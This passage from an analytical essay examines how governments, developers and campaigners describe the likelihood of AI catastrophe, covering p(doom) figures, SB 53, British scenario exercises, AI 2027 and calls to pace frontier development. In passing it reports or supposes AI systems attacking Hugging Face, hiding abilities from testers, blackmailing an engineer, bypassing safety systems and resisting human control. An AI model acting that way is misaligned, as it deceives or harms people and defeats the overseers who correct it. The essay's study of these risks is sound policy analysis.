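Less than two weeks later, governments met in Paris for a summit that the French hosts had named for "action" instead of safety. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told them that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The summit's statement dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability and inclusion. The United States and Britain declined to sign it, and the British government complained that it included too little about national security. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.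 President Trump had already revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The panel had just described the danger in much the same terms as before, so these changes did not reflect a finding by researchers that it was smaller.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Newsom's demand for empirical analysis was part of a wider debate among researchers. During the fight over SB 1047, Bommasani, Narayanan and other academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They thought AI policy was fragmented because people disagreed so much about the risks, and that better science would narrow the disagreement. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as a search engine. They also proposed a plan that would set out in advance which policies should follow from which capabilities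 or harms.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks, though they do not object to evidence itself. Harms that are easy to measure and have happened before produce evidence sooner than diffuse or new harms. The companies that build AI also control much of the information about it and can choose what to disclose. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation.

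The point about who holds the information is their strongest. A government cannot reasonably wait for evidence before requiring the safety reports that would contain it. The comparison with tobacco is weaker. By the mid-1960s, tobacco companies were casting doubt on very good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and there is no comparable evidence for human extinction from AI. The history of tobacco is a reason to ask who benefits from a call for more research, but it doesn't show that the call is mistaken.

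The two sides want many of the same laws. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence, including registering models, assessing risks independently, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it, and they too recommended more disclosure, testing before release and protection for outside researchers. The remaining dispute is over what a government should do if the evidence is still unclear after it has required these measures. Anthropic's experience with its biology tests suggests that the evidence will often be unclear.

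### California tries again

After his veto, Newsom asked several experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise him. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025, with Bommasani among its writers. Its broad view of evidence, which should have pleased both sides, includes simulations, theory and lessons from history as well as observed harm. For example, nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great damage. The report then makes the possibilistic argument that if those who warn of the most extreme risks are right, which it says is uncertain, doing nothing now would be extremely harmful.

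The nuclear example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because physicists can predict an explosion from well-tested theory and AI researchers have no comparable theory. But the report did not rely much on the argument. It recommended transparency, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, all of which would be useful even if the extreme risks never occurred.

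California turned much of this into law with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

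This definition covers disasters far smaller than extinction. An incident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic in California, but only as moderate on the House of Lords' scale. The lower threshold makes the law easier to justify, because a disaster of that size is more probable than extinction and resembles disasters that courts and insurers already deal with. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which requires more than possibility, although the law sets no percentage. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage these risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not prohibit them from releasing a model that is too dangerous.

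### Measuring capabilities without predicting harm

Britain's AI Security Institute informs governments by testing models and reporting what they can do, without claiming that a catastrophe is either possible or probable. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In controlled tests of some skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute presented these as trends in its own results and said it was not making predictions.

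Testing what models can do avoids most of the arguments about p(doom). Someone who thinks extinction is absurd can still accept that a model completed a hacking task, and a regulator can use the result as a trigger for action. But, as with the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed, we cannot infer from a capability shown in a test how often it will harm people. The institute presumably also chooses to test abilities that could matter in a catastrophe, which requires a judgement about what is possible before it measures anything.

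Readers also tend to add a prediction that the testers left out. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* covers a House of Lords discussion in January 2026, in which a minister said that the institute had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months, "with continued growth almost certain". The minister may well be right about growth, but this is a forecast, and one given a very high probability. The minister was far less definite about the danger itself, and said only that the institute was tracking abilities that would test the limits of human control.

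### 2026: security and voluntary review

The second report from Bengio's panel, published in February 2026, described more evidence than the first, including the precautionary safeguards against biological weapons that several companies had added in 2025. Experts still disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI, and the report again presented the evidence dilemma without resolving it.

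The American government returned to the subject through cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains an order that Trump signed on 2 June. Officials would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. They would then ask developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine those models before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive them. Developers may refuse, and the law firm K&L Gates notes in *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval.

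Biden's order had covered models that might evade human control or help attackers. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from safety, such as giving AI the right values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The change in wording matters because a government that looks only for hacking ability may miss a model that hides its abilities from its testers.

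The summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, did not immediately change this approach. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The government now had an official in charge of a subject that many politicians had treated as science fiction in 2023, but American frontier developers still needed no federal licence.

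### Did the wording lead to study instead of restriction?

Most texts that called a catastrophe possible led to research, testing or disclosure:

| Text | Likelihood of the worst outcome | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | "Highly unlikely", according to many experts | None recommended |
| Sunak's speech, 2023 | "Most unlikely" | Testing institute, summit and expert panel |
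| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | Shared research |
| Von der Leyen's speech, 2023 | None | Adopt the AI Act, create a global panel |
| Biden's order, 2023 | None | Compulsory reporting |
| House of Lords committee, 2024 | "Almost certain" not to happen in three years, "highly likely" not in ten | More attention to opportunities and near-term risks |
| International reports, 2024 to 2026 | Experts disagree | None recommended |
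| SB 53, 2025 | Covers "foreseeable and material" risks | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Trump's order, 2026 | None | Voluntary review before release |

We should expect this if governments were reasoning well, since possibility alone supports study much better than it supports a ban. But the table does not show that the wording caused the policy. Some of the writers had no authority to recommend a law, and the Bletchley signatories could only promise what all of them would accept. Biden had to rely on powers that Congress had already granted, which were better suited to collecting information than to licensing. Nearly every government also hoped that AI would make its economy grow and feared falling behind its rivals. For those reasons, governments might have chosen research over restriction whatever the experts had written about likelihood.

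American policy is the best evidence that wording mattered less than politics. A new president revoked Biden's order fifteen months after it was issued, although AI had become more capable in that time and experts' descriptions of the danger had hardly changed.

We also can't tell what effect stating a high probability would have had, because none of these governments stated one. The only text that gave likelihoods for fixed periods gave low ones, and it favoured less emphasis on extreme risks. To learn whether probabilities lead to tougher laws, we would need a government that officially put the chance of catastrophe at, say, ten per cent and then had to explain its response.

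The Trump administration opposed licensing but imposed the clearest restriction on a particular model. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model that showed advanced hacking abilities. Officials could cite a specific model's abilities, and suspending one model is much easier to reverse than halting a whole field.

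## Quoting a number or arguing possibility in public advocacy

Some campaigners state a probability of catastrophe, which they can do more freely than governments. Others call the danger real without saying how large it is, and some predict disaster with near-certainty. At least one has asked AI companies to calculate the odds. Each choice commits the speaker to defending something different.

### Statements without a number

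The sentence about extinction that von der Leyen quoted in 2023 came from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The sentence placed the danger "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said that people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

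People with very different estimates could sign this statement. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand expects eight million deaths on average, enough to rank AI with pandemics. The comparison with nuclear war therefore gives a rough idea of priority, which is a little more than saying that extinction is possible. But signatories did not commit to any level of spending or any law, or say which other problems should receive less attention.

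That made the statement easy to accept and then ignore. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the leaders of all the major AI companies supported it. Only one of them, Elon Musk, had signed a letter earlier that year asking for a pause in AI development. The pause letter put less emphasis on extinction, so most of the leaders signed the graver warning but not the one that asked them to act. Their companies then kept building more powerful models, which they had not promised to stop doing. Newsom similarly accepted that a catastrophe was possible but vetoed the measure.

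The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its "Context" section says that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, which gives a timeline for the companies' goal but not for the danger. The section also predicts that AI tools will bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and it treats these tools as separate from superintelligence. If they are separable, a prohibition would sacrifice much less than a general halt, and an advocate could justify it at a lower probability of catastrophe. Critics will probably ask which medical advances would still be possible without superintelligence before they ask about p(doom), so signatories should be ready to answer.

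### Personal figures

At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well". These figures leave no probability for outcomes in between, so he probably did not mean them as a careful forecast. The question was about the destruction of humanity, but "really, really badly" could also describe a dictatorship or a long depression.

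Other well-known estimates are also hard to compare. In a September 2026 survey of them, Axios repeated Hinton's without saying when he gave it or what period it covered. The economist Noah Smith gave separate figures on Shapira's podcast for two events, and said that his estimate had since risen.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
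| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Lina Khan, 2023 | 15% | "Doom", undefined | Not stated |
| Noah Smith, earlier figures | 0.1% | Total extinction | Not stated |
| Noah Smith, earlier figures | About 1% | Collapse of civilisation | Not stated |

Smith gave both figures at the same time, yet they differ tenfold. A newspaper could present him as almost unconcerned or moderately worried, depending on which one it printed.

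A listener who hears only a speaker's probability of catastrophe cannot tell whether the speaker wants a ban. Lina Khan put her p(doom) at 15 per cent and called herself an optimist when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and want a worldwide prohibition. Khan may have had a milder event in mind, or she may have meant that 15 per cent was low compared with other people's answers. Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and said after his company released a new model in July 2025 that he would like to be alive to see what happens even if it turned out badly.

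A number can also signal which camp a person belongs to. Shapira's podcast introduces the question with a jingle, and a guest who answers "0.1 per cent" or "90 per cent" tells the audience which side's arguments to expect. People who use figures this way have a reason to choose one that suits their friends and to keep it when the evidence changes. I suspect this happens often, though nobody can tell from a single answer.

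Stating a figure also invites questions about the speaker's own conduct. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a one per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, including two members of your family. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example works because the gain is so small. A one per cent risk might be worth taking if a passenger were having a heart attack, and people who build AI typically think its benefits will be that important. But a developer who quotes 10 or 25 per cent has to argue that the benefits are large enough, or that the danger would be worse if others built the technology instead, while one who says only that AI "could" be catastrophic rarely has to.

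Most of these problems come from omissions that an advocate can correct in a sentence or two. An advocate might say, "If companies build superintelligence by 2040 under present laws, I think there is a 10 per cent chance that it kills nearly everyone. With this treaty I would say 6 per cent." The listener now knows the event, the date and how much the treaty is supposed to help, which advocates usually leave out. The figures are still a personal judgement, as reliable or unreliable as other experts' estimates, and the speaker should say so.

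An advocate who distrusts personal probability estimates can cite a survey instead. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. A survey figure sounds less like one person's opinion, but it commits the advocate to defending the survey, including who replied and how the question was worded.

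### Near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. They argue directly for this prediction and don't give a percentage, on the grounds that an outcome can be much easier to predict than the route to it. For example, a beginner playing a strong chess program can easily predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

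The "if" in the title is another good reason to avoid quoting a p(doom). An ordinary p(doom) combines the chance that somebody builds superintelligence with the chance that it then kills us. Suppose a campaigner is 95 per cent sure that superintelligence would be fatal and puts the chance that anyone builds it at 40 per cent. Their p(doom) is 38 per cent. If a treaty then cut the chance of anyone building it to 10 per cent, their p(doom) would fall to 9.5 per cent, though they would still be 95 per cent sure that superintelligence would be fatal. The conditional claim expresses that belief more clearly.

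It also commits them to proving far more than their policy requires. If researchers had a 30 per cent chance of learning to control superintelligence in time, the claim that everyone dies would be much too confident, but the 70 per cent chance of failure would still be an overwhelming reason not to build it. A reader who finds one plausible way to survive may still think the whole case has failed. The claim also gives no date, so an advocate who relies on the book needs a separate argument for acting this year.

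Amodei criticises this style of argument in a January 2026 essay, which Zvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and complains that some people demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Zvi thinks Amodei sometimes caricatures the people he criticises, and the first complaint doesn't apply to the book, which argues that humanity can survive by not building superintelligence. The second complaint is more serious, because nobody has a reliable theory of which goals an AI system will acquire, and that ignorance is a better reason to fear disaster than to be nearly sure of it.

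People often move between certainty and possibility within a few words. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, would "expect" a permanent loss of control if companies built superintelligence before making alignment more robust. He added that "most people could die" if that happened. "Expect" presumably means more than 50 per cent, while "could" gives no likelihood. He may be fairly sure about the loss of control and unsure what would follow. But summarising the passage as "an OpenAI director expects most people to die" would present a possibility as a forecast.

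### Asking developers to calculate the odds

The Guardian reported in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students recommend that AI companies calculate the "Compton constant", which they define as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control.

The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Before the first test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction and destroy the world. According to the Guardian, Compton said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of such a reaction to be "slightly less" than one in three million. Other accounts of the same interview give the figure as three in a million, which is nine times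 as high, so a campaigner should check the original interview before quoting either figure.

Whatever the exact figure was, the physicists could compare the energy that fusion in the air would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. If the losses were always greater, the reaction would die out. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation for a machine's goals or for how well people will supervise it. Tegmark's own calculations gave 90 per cent, according to PC Gamer, but a company could get one in a million from more favourable assumptions.

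Tegmark knows that companies would rather express confidence than publish a method, and he has told them, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He wants several companies to agree on a standard calculation of the danger, because a shared result would put political pressure on them to make their systems safe. The demand is clever because an advocate can make it without having a p(doom), by arguing only that the danger is serious and that the people creating it should have to estimate it.

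If advocates demand that companies calculate the risk of catastrophe before proceeding, a low answer will be weak evidence of safety, because it comes from organisations that want to proceed. NASA's managers put the risk of a shuttle disaster about a thousand times lower than its engineers did. If no honest calculation is possible, the demand amounts to a ban, and advocates should say in advance whether they intend one. The demand also needs to include a maximum acceptable risk, because a government that receives an answer of one in 10,000 still has to decide whether that is low enough.

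### The 2026 campaign to slow AI development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It says that companies may be close to automating AI research and that there is "a real risk" that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but it gives no probability. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* prints the full text, which had 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask it to slow anything down.

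The letter argues from possibility, and its modest request suits that kind of argument. It asks for preparation, in the form of tools for a slowdown, which people can support even if they doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be needed. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Zvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Even so, only about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, according to a count that Zvi quotes, though the share was much higher among senior researchers. Nearly a quarter of the signatories in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, were anonymous.

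Soares objected that the letter was still too soft. Its opening calls a dramatically better future "not guaranteed", which he thought was a strange way to describe a situation where experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or more than 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately.

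This argument works if even the lowest figure is high enough, so it does not depend on Soares being right about 90 per cent. But he leaves out the people with the lowest estimates, such as the superforecasters, whose median for extinction was 0.38 per cent. Drivers can also usually take another road when a bridge closes. If a halt to AI development would make people give up far more than drivers do, 2 per cent might not be enough to justify it. The letter's request would be justified at any of these figures, so adding them might have lost signatures without strengthening the case for that request.

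In September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI went further and called on the companies to agree among themselves on a slower pace (New York State Assembly, 2026). They gave no probability of catastrophe, but said coordinated pacing was "likely" the only way to prevent one. They also wanted to "eliminate" the risk, a standard that no pacing agreement could meet. "Reduce" would have been easier to defend and would have supported the same request.

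That month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could have caused "catastrophic damage". He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

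He gives no probability for this, so the argument is possibilistic, but it is more specific than most. It has a mechanism, an approximate date and a size, and it starts from a real event. A government could use it to plan for a particular emergency. It is still hard to prove wrong, because he says only that agents could be capable of the attack. If no botnet has appeared by September 2027, he can reply that no agents tried. Testing what the agents can do would be a fairer check.

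Amodei also says what the delay would be for, which many advocates of a slowdown do not. He thinks that pausing in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that studying them for one or two extra years could "greatly reduce" the risk. In the break-even formula's terms, he claims a large r, the share of the risk that a measure removes, but doesn't give a p. His claim is useful to a legislator who already has an estimate of p, but it isn't enough by itself to show that the delay is justified.

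By November he had a better answer to the p(doom) question than his 25 per cent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as "grim cosmic dice, with some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". This is a good objection to quoting one number as though no policy could change it, but it still leaves a role for probabilities, since "very small" describes one. Someone who says that a law would make the risk very small should be willing to say roughly how large it would be without the law.

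### "Far from certain" and still urgent

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, is probably the most authoritative argument of this kind so far. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid acceleration in which AI systems that develop better AI systems compress years of progress into months or less.

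According to a summary published by GovAI, only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, whereas automated researchers could be copied to do the work of millions and then build better successors. The Hungarian news site Qubit, in *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), reports that in some models progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks. In the most extreme case, losing control of such systems could end in extinction.

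Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the researchers consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. Computing power may run short, some research may be hard to automate, each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and training a new model may take too long. The paper therefore presents the explosion as a serious possibility, supported by a mechanism and some early evidence, but does not claim that the explosion or the extinction is probable. Its case for urgency also rests on a possibility, that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close" (quoted in Olson).

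Governments could justify most of what Chan and colleagues recommend without knowing whether an intelligence explosion is likely. These measures include reports from companies on how much of their research they have automated, independent auditors inside the companies, and emergency plans for events such as a loss of control.

The summary also mentions a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. Although it is a restriction, bare possibility would support it much better than it supports an immediate halt, provided legislators set the limit well above the ordinary pace of progress. The limit would then work like an if-then commitment, burdening companies only if something like an explosion had begun. If the sceptics are right that the obstacles will prevent one, companies would lose little beyond the cost of measuring and reporting their progress. A limit set below the current pace would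 need a different argument that includes at least a rough probability.

### Finding out which wording works

A warning about extinction reached a huge audience in the autumn of 2026, but it is unclear which wording was responsible. Axios reports that a post by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, received more than 110 million views. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger then supported him by arguing both possibility and probability, saying that AI "could kill all humans" and giving his own estimate of over 10 per cent. A television presenter on TPT felt he had to explain that people who quote a 10 per cent chance are not talking about a chatbot that is out to kill everybody. These events came within weeks of the reports on the Hugging Face attack, which had probably made people more willing to listen.

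An organisation could test which wording to use by showing randomly chosen people the same short text with only one sentence changed. One group would read that AI "could cause human extinction", another that some experts see "a 10 per cent chance" of it, and a third would read no warning. Each group would need about 1,600 people for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points in support for a law.

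The questions should cover audits and a pause separately, because quoting a number might win support for one and make the other look extreme. A version that says "1 in 10" would also be worth adding, since college graduates' answers in the survey differed so much when researchers changed the format. The organisers should also ask those who read "could" what probability they think the writer had in mind. If the typical answer is 20 per cent, campaigners who leave out the number to avoid exaggerating are leading readers to assume a higher one than they would have stated.

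## Presenting scenarios without probabilities to policymakers

An adviser can describe over several pages how AI might cause a catastrophe, instead of just saying that it "could". Government offices and think tanks write such scenarios, without probabilities, mainly to test whether a policy would work in very different futures. But a minister may take a scenario as a prediction and prepare only for that future, or take it as fiction and not prepare at all.

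### What a scenario can test

Suppose a government plans to license the few companies that train the most powerful models. The licence would cover most of the danger if two American companies dominate and everyone else rents their systems, but very little if developers in many countries release equally powerful models that anyone can download and alter. The government can discover this weakness without knowing how likely the second scenario is. But correcting it might mean regulating thousands of small developers, and the government needs some idea of the likelihood to decide whether that is worthwhile. If the correction is easy, or also useful in the first scenario, the government can skip that judgement.

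Scenarios presented to policymakers should be varied, but they need not each be probable. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five, ranging from a new "AI winter" (a collapse of progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion. The think tank chose them for their diversity as well as their plausibility.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) describes a different test, in which an advocate tries to write a plausible story where the proposed policy makes the world better, and looks for where the story runs into difficulties. This is useful because advocates often describe the catastrophe in detail but say little about how their policy would prevent it. However, a skilful writer can make a bad policy succeed in a story, so an opponent should check it too.

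### Britain's five futures

The British government's main example is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). The office developed the scenarios quickly for the 2023 safety summit, with advice from more than 70 experts.

GO-Science began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. It then compared the outcomes and eliminated combinations that seemed incoherent or particularly implausible. That left 13, and experts voted to help choose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting.

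GO-Science called all five scenarios plausible, meaning that the experts it spoke to generally felt they could happen. Likelihood therefore served only to exclude combinations, and nobody ranked the rest. The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so the presence of the most capable AI on GO-Science's scale in two of the five does not imply a 40 per cent chance of such AI arriving by 2030.

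GO-Science also left out any new action by the British government, so that officials could try their own policies on each future. It excluded largely benign scenarios for the same reason. Yet it says it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so every scenario contains an assumption that GO-Science rejects. This is harmless when an official is using the scenarios to test a law, but it would seriously mislead anyone who read them as forecasts, because they are all gloomier than the future GO-Science thinks is possible.

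### What 32 members of the public thought

The research company Thinks discussed the scenarios with 32 people, chosen for their varied backgrounds and opinions of AI, in three places. Each person attended one workshop in person and then another online. Facilitators explained that the scenarios focused on risks and assumed no new regulation, and reminded people throughout that more positive futures were plausible. The participants then discussed the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each scenario.

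| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | How plausible participants found it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open models cause accidents and help criminals | Largely plausible; some felt it was already starting |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs and the public turns against them | Inevitable |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, with more tools for malicious use | Somewhat plausible if regulation is poor |
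| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very capable AI spreads fast, and one system may be too general to evaluate fully | Mixed views |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest | Divided |

Participants agreed that safety mattered more than capability, and they found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. They preferred the AI Disappoints scenario because it frightened them least. They also saw one of the scenarios as inevitable, even though GO-Science had presented none of them as a prediction. This suggests that a disclaimer may not stop people from treating a scenario as a forecast, but the evidence is weak. The participants may already have expected mass unemployment, and no comparison group discussed AI without reading the scenarios.

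The wording may also have influenced participants. In GO-Science's main summary of the Knife's Edge scenario, one system may have become impossible to evaluate in every use. In the table of participants' views, the same system may be able to "bypass safety systems". One participant worried that AI would get smarter than people and bypass security. If the workshops used the second description, that person was partly repeating what the organisers had told them. GO-Science acknowledges that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked, and 32 people cannot represent the country.

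### The 2026 update

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) presents five new scenarios. AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" and continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work from 2029, and the leading system secretly acquires goals that lead it to resist human control. GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the report's scope and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

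GO-Science still makes some judgements of likelihood. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030, whereas in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. If that expectation is right, Open Frontier is less likely than not, and an official who gave all five scenarios equal weight would be ignoring GO-Science's own view. GO-Science could have helped by adding a sentence under each scenario saying which of its features it considers unlikely, without giving percentages.

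The update also shows how quickly a range of plausible futures can go out of date. In 2023, the low extreme for capability was AI that mostly answered requests under human supervision. In 2026, even the lowest score describes systems substantially more capable than today's. A department that had divided its effort equally among the five scenarios would have spent a fifth of it on AI Disappoints, which soon became much less likely. Scenario writers who decline to give probabilities should at least say when they will review the set.

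GO-Science reports that departments have used the first set of scenarios widely, including to stress-test policies, but its foreword and summary do not name a policy that changed as a result. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists the questions GO-Science wants departments to ask, such as where a plan fails and what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching. Departments could answer these questions without changing any policy. Better evidence of use would be two drafts of the same policy, from before and after a stress test, with a note of what officials changed and why.

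### AI 2027

AI 2027, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known AI scenario of recent years. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research, improve rapidly and acquire goals of their own. In one of its two endings, the race with China continues and AI kills humanity, while in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

AI 2027 gives its scenario some weight, since its authors offered it as their best guess and later called it "a descriptive forecast". But they did not put a probability on the story as a whole, and "best guess" is easy to misunderstand. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but its probability is only 0.6 per cent. Similarly, a detailed story can be more likely than any other detailed story and still almost certainly not happen. The authors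 later clarified that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AI with broadly human abilities, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

Other people described the scenario with less care. In an article called *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked how likely the scenario was and answered that its authors acknowledge their uncertainty, "but look at the news". Recent progress mostly supports the early steps of the scenario and is little evidence of whether AI would turn against people. Douthat (2025) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The interview mixed prediction with fiction. Its headline mentioned "the forecast for 2027", and Douthat's opening questions included when Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films,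 would be fully operational.

Critics, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who persistently criticizes AI companies' claims, complained that the story offered vivid detail instead of showing that its events were likely. The blogger titotal examined the forecasting model behind the story and objected to its assumptions. In one version of the model, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. AI could then do tasks of unlimited length in under four years, however short the tasks it started with. People who read only the story would not know how much its timing depended on such an assumption.

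Vice President J. D. Vance told Douthat in another interview that May that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. He took the question seriously, but he focused on competition with China rather than the risk of losing control of AI. American politicians already saw AI as a contest with China, so he probably did not get that idea from the scenario. His remark also does not show that reading it changed any policy.

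### What lawmakers heard

At a hearing on AI held by a House committee on China on 25 June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines (US Congress, 2025). He then warned that China is trying to dominate human-level AI, and called the "nightmare scenario" a wake-up call for Congress. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that members of both parties were adamant that America must lead.

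The clip does not support that conclusion by itself. Machines that escape human control would be dangerous whoever built them, so the same clip could introduce a speech in favour of slowing down. A scenario without a probability does not settle which policy to choose, and listeners tend to choose the one they already prefer. The hearing took place twelve weeks after AI 2027 appeared, but members had other sources to draw on. One asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model tried to blackmail an engineer.

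Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, considered the hearing the most serious discussion of human-level AI that Congress had ever held. Zvi quotes him at length in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Wildeford takes the clip as a sign that members now think a machine uprising could literally happen. He wants Congress to take the subject seriously, which may have influenced his interpretation. Krishnamoorthi may also have chosen a famous film simply to get attention.

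People who brief lawmakers in private have described similar progress. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on powerful AI, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians since late 2024 and that very few were up to date on AI. Her account is the only evidence of how the meetings went, and politicians who agree to meet a campaign group may be more sympathetic than those who decline. An independent interviewer would learn more by asking the parliamentarians a month later what they remembered.
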